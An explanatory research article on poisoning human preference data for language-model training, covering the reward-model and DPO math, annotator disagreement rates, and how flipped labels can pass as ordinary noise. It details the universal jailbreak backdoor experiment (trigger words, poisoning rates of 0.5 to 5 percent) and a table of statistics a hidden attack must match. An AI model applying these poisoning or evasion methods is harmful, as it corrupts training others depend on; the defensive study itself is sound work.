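# Low-rate poisoning of human feedback that passes for ordinary annotator disagreement

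## What is preference feedback, and how can it be poisoned?

Preference feedback is a record of which of two answers a person judged better. Developers of large language models collect it because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact or the right amount of caution, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. They then use it to adjust the model so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones.

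Each item of preference data, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking one answer as preferred. The label comes from an annotator, who may be a paid worker, an ordinary user, or an AI system acting as judge.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker can poison preference pairs simply by marking the wrong answer as preferred. Well-meaning annotators sometimes do the same by mistake, and for many pairs neither choice is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, so two reasonable annotators may disagree. A saboteur's labels can therefore pass for ordinary disagreement. How much damage they can do depends first on how a single label affects training.

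### From a label to a reward

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy. An annotator picks answer A, which is advice to check first whether the remedy already contains ibuprofen or a similar drug, over answer B, which is a short, cheerful yes.

Most training methods interpret this label through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. It rests on the assumption that every answer has a hidden score, the reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

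$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, annotators should choose A about 73 percent of the time and B about 27 percent, so the formula already allows for disagreement. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

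Nobody can observe these hidden rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ is the answer labeled as preferred, $y_l$ is the rejected answer, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset, and the logarithm is natural. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another recent textbook, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

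Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If the honest label prefers A, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If an attacker flips the label, swapping the preferred and rejected answers, the rewards stay the same but the loss rises to $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, and the slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pushes on the gap between the two rewards. The slope has a size of 0.27 for the honest label, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the flipped label, which narrows it. A label that contradicts what the reward model has already learned therefore pushes harder than one that confirms it, in this case almost three times as hard.

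A single label still rarely changes which answer the reward model prefers. If a hundred pairs are so alike that the model treats them as interchangeable, and 75 labels favour the cautious answer, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals $\log(75/25)$, or 1.10. An attacker who flips five of the 75 lowers the best gap to $\log(70/30)$, or 0.85, which leaves the cautious answer comfortably ahead. If a rarer subject has only ten such pairs, with eight labels favouring caution, five flips move the best gap from 1.39 to −0.85, and the reward model ranks the careless answer first. Real reward models carry over what they learn from one subject to another, so these sums are only a rough guide, but they show that the effect of a given number of flips depends on how many labels cover the subject.

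### From a reward to the finished model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next has the language model write its own answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the objective, which amounts to making this quantity as large as possible:

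$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. Their ratio $\rho_\theta$ is how many times as likely an answer is now as it was before preference training. The average is over prompts from the dataset and answers that the model in training writes. The average of $\log \rho_\theta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ and is zero when they agree. The developer chooses a positive number $\beta$ to set how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start giving answers that the reward model no longer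 scores accurately, or repeat a handful of high-scoring answers.

In the exact solution to this objective, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. For the ibuprofen pair, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. If poisoning has reversed the gap, the odds shift towards B by the same factor. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows that a loose penalty (a small $\beta$) magnifies the reward model's errors.

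Annotators take no part in this stage. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, stress that an attacker among them can neither choose the model's answers nor label them, because the reward model does the scoring. At most, the attacker supplies some of the prompts, if the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. A poisoned label affects the finished model only if it first distorts the reward model and the language model then happens to write answers that score higher because of the distortion.

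### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the detour. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward. An answer's reward then equals $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself, averaged over the preference pairs in the dataset:

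$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training the model and the reference policy are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the ibuprofen pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, whichever answer is labelled as preferred. Suppose that some steps later the model is four times as likely as the reference policy to give answer A and half as likely to give answer B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the implied reward gap is $0.1 \times \log 8$, or 0.21, and the loss is 0.59 with the honest label and 0.80 with the flipped one. A training step on the honest label raises the probability of A and lowers that of B with a weight of 0.45, while a step on the flipped label does the opposite with a slightly larger weight of 0.55 (both weights are then multiplied by $\beta$).

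*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) restates a simple version of this for log-linear models, a simplified class in which fixed features of an answer determine its probability. Swapping a pair's label shifts that pair's contribution to the training step by a fixed amount, however far training has progressed. The shift depends on $\beta$ and on how much the two answers' features differ.

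DPO also uses the text of the answers more directly than RLHF does. Training on a flipped pair makes the originally rejected answer B itself more likely. An attacker who can write the answers as well as label them can therefore choose the words that training pushes the model towards.

### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text, no longer relies on preference data alone. When a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code, developers now reward the model for being right. Lambert describes modern post-training as a mixture of imitating good answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with these verifiable rewards. The proportions vary widely. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable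 answers. DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model, was trained far more on checkable problems, but its last training stage also used reward models trained on general preferences.

Preferences still govern style, judgment, and tasks for which nobody can write a checker, such as writing long research reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write grading criteria for such reports, with human preferences as the main reward. Adding rewards for format and for quality as judged by a language model improved agreement with held-out human preferences by less than one percentage point.

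Companies disclose little about their training pipelines, but enough to show that human feedback is a possible route for poisoning. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the training summary, chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may also go into training, although Anthropic does not specify whether the thumbs rating itself serves as a label. Lambert finds the same ambiguity across the industry. Depending on the application, a company may train on its users' votes or only use them to compare models.

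AI judges have taken over much of the rest, largely because of cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than one cent. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of the two they use. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Scattered errors from poisoning would therefore stand out less in human data, where such errors are normal, than among the labels of a consistent AI judge. But anyone who managed to bias the judge would bias all of its labels at once.

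### Kinds of attack

An attacker can poison preference data through label flips or data injection. A label flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers in an existing pair, while data injection adds new pairs. Yang and colleagues limit the label-flipping attacker to choosing and swapping at most $K$ of the $N$ pairs, so the poisoning rate is at most $K/N$. After a flip, every prompt and answer in the dataset is still genuine, and only the label is wrong. Injected pairs contain text that the attacker chose, which an inspector might notice.

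Attacks also differ in when the bad behaviour appears. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's universal jailbreak backdoor, a secret word meant to make the model comply with any harmful request, is the best-known case for preference data. An untriggered attack changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) study both in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* and consider added triggers less practical because the annotator must be able to edit prompts. That objection is fair for secret words but weaker when the trigger is a topic that real users already ask about, since an attacker can wait for pairs on that topic and flip their preference labels.

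Finally, attackers differ in how broad a harm they want. Some want a model that is less helpful or less safe in general, while others want one narrow change, such as a recommendation for a particular product or bad advice about a particular drug. Yang and colleagues treat the targeted attacker as a special case of the label-flipper, who selects pairs to move training towards a chosen behaviour. Routine testing tends to reveal general damage but may miss a narrow change, because a tester has to ask about the right subject to find it.

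These distinctions can combine in different ways. The universal jailbreak backdoor needs a trigger but enables a broad range of harm, and Rando and Tramèr also study a version restricted to a single harmful topic. To simulate their attacker, they appended the secret word to the prompts of existing pairs and swapped the answers. This changes the prompts as well as the labels, so the results do not necessarily apply to an attacker who can only change labels.

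### What each attacker controls

| Attacker | Prompt | Answers | Label | Sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who writes prompts and labels | Writes it | The model writes them, in response to the attacker's prompt | Chooses it | Own pairs |
| Annotator who only labels | No control | No control | Chooses it | Assigned pairs |
| User who votes | Own chat messages | The model writes them | Casts a vote, which the developer may ignore | Own conversations |
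| Supplier of a dataset | Writes or edits it | Writes or edits them | Chooses it | The whole dataset |

Rando and Tramèr consider an attacker who both writes prompts and labels the answers. Anthropic collected the preference data it published in 2022 this way, with the same person writing each prompt and ranking the two answers. Such a person can put a trigger word in a prompt and then rank the harmful answer higher. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could assign writing and ranking to different annotators, who would then have to conspire to carry out the attack.

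An annotator who only labels can poison the data only by flipping labels. This attacker cannot choose which pairs arrive, but can label nearly all of them honestly and flip labels on just one subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute the opportunity for poisoning to the growing practice of outsourcing annotation. However, their more sophisticated attacks assume an attacker who first trains a model on the complete, clean dataset and then picks the most influential pairs to poison. A worker who sees only a queue of assigned pairs cannot do that.

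A user of a chat product has even less control. Users often give a thumbs up or down to a single answer, which the developer must either combine with other answers into a pair or use in a training method that accepts single ratings. Users do write the prompts, so they can influence what the model writes before they vote on it. Easier access compensates for their limited control, because signing up for a chat product is much easier than getting hired by a data vendor.

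The supplier of a dataset has the most power, since they can examine the whole collection and then change any part of any pair. Rafailov and colleagues remark that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering their own, and Lambert reports that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human data. A team that does so relies on decisions made by people it doesn't know. The supplier does not control how the developer later filters the data or mixes it with data from elsewhere.

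### Disagreement as cover

The Bradley–Terry model gives the earlier pair a 73 percent chance of a label for A, so about one honest label in four should be for B. A reviewer who examines a single label for B therefore has no reason to suspect it. Only a pattern across labels would justify suspicion, for example if one annotator's unusual labels all concern the same subject or all favour the same kind of answer.

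Developers also discard some information that might help detect flipped labels. Lambert describes early annotation schemes in which workers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, and the developer then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training. After that, a flipped label on a near-tie looks the same as one on a lopsided pair. And when each pair has only one label, nobody can compare it with a second person's judgment.

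Poisoned labels are easier to hide where honest annotators often disagree. If the attacker wants the model to give plainly dangerous instructions, the poisoned labels must favour answers that nearly every honest annotator would reject, so they are hard to pass off as ordinary disagreement. A slight preference for one brand, or for the more casual of two medical answers, is much easier to explain as a matter of taste.

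Honest disagreement, then, means how often, and in what pattern, well-meaning annotators differ from one another or make mistakes. An attacker must flip enough labels, in a concentrated enough pattern, to change what the model does, while keeping the flips few and scattered enough to pass for ordinary human variation. Can someone who controls a small share of the labels implant a backdoor or a narrow harmful behaviour within these limits?

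## How often do honest annotators disagree?

Two people comparing the same pair of answers typically pick the same one 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random. Published figures vary partly because some measure agreement between two annotators, others between annotators and the researchers who hired them, and others between a person and an AI judge.

### Early figures

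*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, reports that annotators agreed with each other on 72 percent of comparisons. On one subset, they agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. The researchers had written the instructions, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain much of the disagreement.

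The rates were similar for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that handled a much wider range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6 percent agreement among the annotators who produced the training data. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the preference data that Rando and Tramèr later poisoned. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63 percent of roughly 320 pairs. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it had not filtered workers by agreement.

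These rates count matches between two fallible judges, so they understate the reliability of a single label. Suppose that each label departs from the majority view with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Two annotators then match if both follow the majority or both depart from it:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

On this assumption, 73 percent agreement means that about one label in six goes against the majority, and 63 percent means about one in four. An attacker who controls one or two percent of the labels would add far fewer dissenting labels than honest annotators already produce.

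### Datasets with several labels per pair

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual annotators' labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only with those labels combined. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, preferences diverged on 39 percent. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators judged each of 12,000 pairs, they diverged on 24 percent. The count leaves out pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

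A disagreement rate of 39 percent is no higher than we would expect from the early figures. If one label in six is a dissent, about half of all pairs with four labels should contain at least one disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes strong disagreements more than mild ones. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

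Cleaning the data raises kappa a great deal. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings and 0.706 after the vendor improved its quality control, with about half of all annotations excluded in the process. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for a successor dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, but they had kept only the three labels per pair that agreed most and dropped any pair on which even those three differed widely. Their figure describes only the labels left after filtering, so it is a poor estimate of how much annotators disagree before it.

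People are not very consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one personalized with facts about them and one not. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). The sample is small and the choice is unusually personal, but much of the disagreement between annotators must come from individuals' own inconsistency.

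AI judges tend to agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students agreed with each other on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs, while a student and an AI judge agreed on 90 percent, and AI judges agreed with each other even more often. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a wider gap for comparisons of research ideas, with agreement of 44 percent between people, 64 to 65 percent between a person and an AI judge, and 82 percent between two AI judges. Most of the disagreements between people involved ties, and people chose opposite answers in only about 10 percent of cases. AI judges do much worse when the right answer depends on the individual. In the personalization study, an AI judge predicted participants' clear preferences only 59.6 percent of the time.

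### Why people differ

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divergent pairs and categorised the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Annotators often favour longer answers, but the strength of this preference evidently varies from person to person. Formatting, such as lists versus paragraphs, contributed to 20 percent in MultiPref and 32 percent in HelpSteer2. Vague prompts, where both answers reflected a reasonable interpretation, accounted for 20 and 22 percent. Factual errors and other defects, which one annotator may catch and another miss, contributed to 14 and 24 percent.

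Annotators disagree about more than style. Many disagreements in MultiPref were about whether a model should refuse a request, or which of two refusals was better. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. Opinions differed widely within every country.

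Vague instructions add to the disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Agreeing on a standard can greatly reduce disagreement. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers reached about 95 percent agreement on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

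Even careful people find it hard to rank answers of similar quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified human raters were often inconsistent when comparing complex, high-quality answers. Some labels reflect no opinion at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Carelessness is common enough that data teams plan for it. The personalization study discarded 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, came with failed attention checks or showed other abnormal behaviour.

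### Mistakes and differences of opinion

A label is a mistake if the annotator would withdraw it after a second look, for example because they had overlooked a false statement. It is a difference of opinion if they would stand by it.

Legitimate differences may be very common on contested subjects. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many answers as they liked instead of forcing a choice. Of the 107 prompts, 79 percent had two or more answers that were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The prompts were value-laden local questions, so the percentage would presumably be lower for requests such as debugging code.

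*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring an error rate. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, re-judged 100 random pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data without seeing the original labels. They counted 13 pairs as mislabelled, 18 as ties and 69 as correct.

The 13 percent rate did not hold in a second experiment, where raters judged another 100 random pairs from a differently constructed training set and counted 33 as mislabelled, 8 as ties and 59 as correct. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between two samples of this size, so the result must depend on which pairs went into the training set or on how strictly the raters judged them. Excluding ties, the raters agreed with the original labels 84 percent of the time in the first sample and 64 percent in the second, which is close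 to the 63 percent agreement that Anthropic found between its own researchers and crowdworkers. "Mislabelled" is a strong word here, because it means only that the new raters preferred the other answer, and the original annotator might still have defended the choice.

### Three models of noise

To judge whether poisoned labels look natural, a data team needs a model of natural noise. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that annotator $j$ labels pair $i$ against the majority view. Three simple models are:

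- **Uniform noise:** $q_{ij} = \varepsilon$. Every label is equally likely to be flipped, whatever the pair and whoever the annotator.
- **Closeness noise:** $q_{ij} = \sigma(-|\Delta_i|)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the reward gap between the two answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. The flip probability is 50 percent when the gap is 0, 27 percent when it is 1 and 5 percent when it is 3.
- **Annotator noise:** $q_{ij} = \varepsilon_j$. Each annotator has their own flip rate. In a richer version the rate also depends on the kind of pair, because one person dislikes long answers and another dislikes refusals.

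Uniform noise fits the average agreement rates well, but it doesn't explain why agreement varies with difficulty. In the summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If everyone, including the researchers, departed from the majority view at random on 17 percent of pairs, the expected figure would be 78 percent. But the researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model, and on about 80 percent of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. Uniform noise would give the same rate for both.

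How close the two responses are in quality explains that difference. The best evidence comes from a reward model that Anthropic trained on helpfulness data alone. Its accuracy on held-out labels rose with the gap between its scores for the two responses, almost exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The later personalization study offers weaker evidence. People repeated 73.9 percent of their "much better" choices and 58.6 percent of their "slightly better" ones, but with only 75 repeats, the gap between those rates could be due to chance.

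Close answers cannot explain all of the disagreement, however. On 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. If the answers were merely close, most annotators would report a tie or a slight preference.

Annotators also differ in systematic ways. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average, so their errors leaned towards leniency and did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not have screened for it at hiring. The effect may be smaller when people choose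 between two answers instead of rating single prompts. In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training data with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for annotators in it, which suggests that most preferences were shared.

The data support the view that disagreement depends on both how close the two responses are in quality and how noisy the annotator is, and they count against uniform noise. These studies measured the two effects separately, so how much each contributes is unclear. An attacker's flipped label may therefore pass for ordinary disagreement even when one response is clearly better, if it comes from an annotator with a record of unusual judgments.

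### What a hidden attack would have to match

A data team can use these findings to profile its own honest labels. To pass for ordinary disagreement, poisoned data would have to match all of the following statistics.

| Statistic | How to compute it | What honest data have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | Give some pairs to several annotators and count matches | Roughly 60 to 80 percent between people, before filtering |
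| Agreement per annotator | Compare each annotator with colleagues or experts on shared pairs | About 65 to 85 percent in the summarization project, depending also on difficulty |
| Error by topic | Have experts recheck random pairs within each topic | More dispute over refusals and contested values; 13 and 33 percent "mislabelled" in the two samples of Min and colleagues |
| Error by closeness | Group pairs by stated strength of preference or by reward gap | Near 50 percent for ties, falling as the gap widens |
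| Direction of dissent | Check whether unusual labels favour longer, first-placed or more permissive answers | Almost no preference for either position in HelpSteer3; a lean towards leniency among inconsistent harm raters |

The finer statistics matter because a small attack barely changes the overall agreement rate. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels and 73 percent agreement, and someone flips 100 of them at random. Agreement falls to about 72 percent, a smaller change than the margin of error on the InstructGPT figure. But if all 100 flips fall on a topic with only 500 labels, the share of dissenting labels on that topic rises from 16 to about 30 percent. Whether auditors would notice this depends on how many labels they can recheck.

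Many datasets do not allow these calculations. Anthropic's 2022 release has one annotator per prompt and does not record who supplied which label, so an outside user cannot compute agreement between annotators or trace a suspicious pattern to one person. OpenAI also collected a single label for most summary comparisons, but it drew 10 to 20 percent of each annotator's work from a shared pool to measure agreement. Community Alignment, the dataset Meta released with its five-country survey, keeps individual judgments and has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

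## How much poisoned feedback does it take to backdoor a model trained with reinforcement learning?

In the best-known experiment, poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference pairs was enough to corrupt the reward model, but creating a working backdoor in the finished language model required poisoning about 5 percent. Rando and Tramèr measured both rates in 2023, on models that are now old. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors, still cites the 5 percent figure for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

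### The universal jailbreak backdoor

The attacker is the prompt-writing annotator introduced earlier, who plants a secret word that unlocks harmful answers. The model should behave safely without the word, so that testers find nothing wrong in ordinary tests. Rando and Tramèr assume, in the attacker's favour, that nobody checks the labels for sabotage and that the developer reuses the same prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

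The data came from the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's 2022 release, about 42,500 pairs. They added the secret word to a random selection of these pairs and flipped their labels. They then trained Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They used the preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, including those from the poisoned pairs. Both the reward model and reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model.

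To test a reward model, they counted how often, in about 2,200 held-out pairs, it gave the higher reward to the answer the original annotator had preferred. They then repeated the test with the secret word added to every prompt.

| Poisoning rate | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, with trigger | 13B accuracy, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
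| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The lowest rate, 0.5 percent, amounts to 212 pairs. (The body of the paper misprints it as 0.05 percent in one place, but the number of pairs and the appendix both point to 0.5.) Even at this rate, the trigger pushed the reward model's accuracy below 50 percent, meaning it favoured the more harmful answer more often than not. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 74 percent, so a developer who checked only that number would have noticed nothing. A trigger that reversed all of the model's choices would lower accuracy to 26 percent, and the 7B model came close to that at 5 percent poisoning.

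Controlling 0.5 percent of all labels is enough because no honest pair contains the secret trigger word, so the attacker controls every label on prompts that do. Six other trigger strings worked about as well.

Selecting which pairs to poison gave the attacker no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. In one variant, the attacker poisoned only the pairs whose harmless and harmful answers a clean reward model scored furthest apart. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, this worked less well than random choice (49.1 percent accuracy with the trigger, against 42.5, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack). At 3 percent it worked better (29.0 against 38.2), and at 5 percent the two were level. Rando and Tramèr consider the two strategies very close. They give no error bars for these figures, so the differences may be due to chance.

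### From the reward model to the finished model

For the last stage, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the 7B reward models. They tested the finished language models on 224 prompts, with and without the secret word, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the secret word from the prompts before scoring so that only the answers could affect the scores.

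The backdoor emerged in both the 7B and 13B models at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, or about 2,100 pairs. It became stronger at 10 percent. In the sample conversations, models trained with 4 percent of pairs poisoned still refused or deflected.

Two changes lowered the threshold to 3 percent, about 1,300 pairs. One was a second pass over the prompts during PPO, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5 percent. The other was to poison only conversations about one harmful topic, murder. That backdoor worked well on murder but poorly on other harmful topics, which would not matter to an attacker who wants one specific harm.

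Reinforcement learning increased the amount of poisoned feedback the attack needed, but it also made a successful attack work on a wider range of prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the secret word worked on new prompts and topics after PPO, but not after supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data.

The finished models were probably less stealthy than the average scores suggest. Harmlessness on prompts without the trigger held up as the poisoning rate rose, but in several of the sample conversations, models at 10 percent poisoning answered the untriggered prompt with only an ellipsis. A clean reward model may rate that as harmless, but any user would notice it. The poisoning may not have caused these replies, since the researchers warn that their training was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

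### Why the second stage weakens the attack

A corrupted reward model can reinforce only the answers that the language model writes. Suppose a model fine-tuned to be harmless gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt once in a thousand tries, and training samples one answer per prompt. With 212 poisoned prompts, the chance that at least one harmful answer is sampled and rewarded is about 19 percent. With 2,100, it is about 88 percent. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but the calculation shows why the attacker needs many poisoned prompts during reinforcement learning, even if a few hundred were enough to corrupt the reward model.

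The effect on the language model also depends on how much higher the harmful answer's reward is, which accuracy doesn't measure. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective given earlier, with $\beta = 0.3$, a harmful answer that starts with a probability of 1 percent, against 99 percent for a safe one, rises to about 5 percent if its reward is higher by 0.5 and to 89 percent if its reward is higher by 2. Rando and Tramèr found that the margins in favour of harmful answers widened as the poisoning rate rose. A reward model that already ranks most triggered pairs the wrong way round may therefore still favour the harmful answers by too little to change the language model.

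Their run with two passes suggests that the margin matters more than repetition. Two passes at 3 percent exposed the model to about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than a single pass at 5 percent did, but produced a weaker backdoor.

The penalty for drifting from the reference policy also makes the attack harder. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive bounds on how many pairs an attacker must inject. For RLHF with this penalty, the bounds depend on $\beta$ and on the gap between the reference policy and the behaviour the attacker wants.

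### Does tolerance of honest mistakes help?

Rando and Tramèr offer a different explanation. Annotators agree so little that RLHF has to tolerate many wrong labels, and they suggest that this tolerance also makes it resistant to poisoning. Their own results are evidence against this. The reward model learns directly from the labels, so the tolerance should appear there first, but poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to compromise it.

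Reward models cope well with random labeling errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones still scored 80 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and one with half its labels replaced scored 76 percent. Random errors fall in both directions and largely cancel out. But poisoned labels on triggered prompts mostly err in the same direction, and there are no honest labels on those prompts to offset them.

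Honest mistakes by annotators could still protect a model by wasting some of the attacker's flips. If an annotator wrongly preferred the more harmful answer, flipping the label corrects the mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, which is higher than both rates that Min and colleagues found by re-judging pairs. If the estimate is right and applies to the harmlessness data, about two in five random flips worked against the attacker. But an attacker who chose only the most clear-cut pairs would have avoided most of this waste, and that attacker did no better overall.

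*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also argues that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors instead of suppressing them. This is compatible with the jailbreak attack failing at low poisoning rates, because an error can grow only once the language model writes answers that benefit from it. The guess about noise tolerance therefore looks mostly wrong, though nobody seems to have tested it directly by varying the rate of honest mistakes and checking whether the poisoning threshold changes.

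### Praising or disparaging a target

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the amplification. The attacker supplies a dataset and adds new pairs to it to make the model mention a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or the drug company Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. The attack uses no secret trigger.

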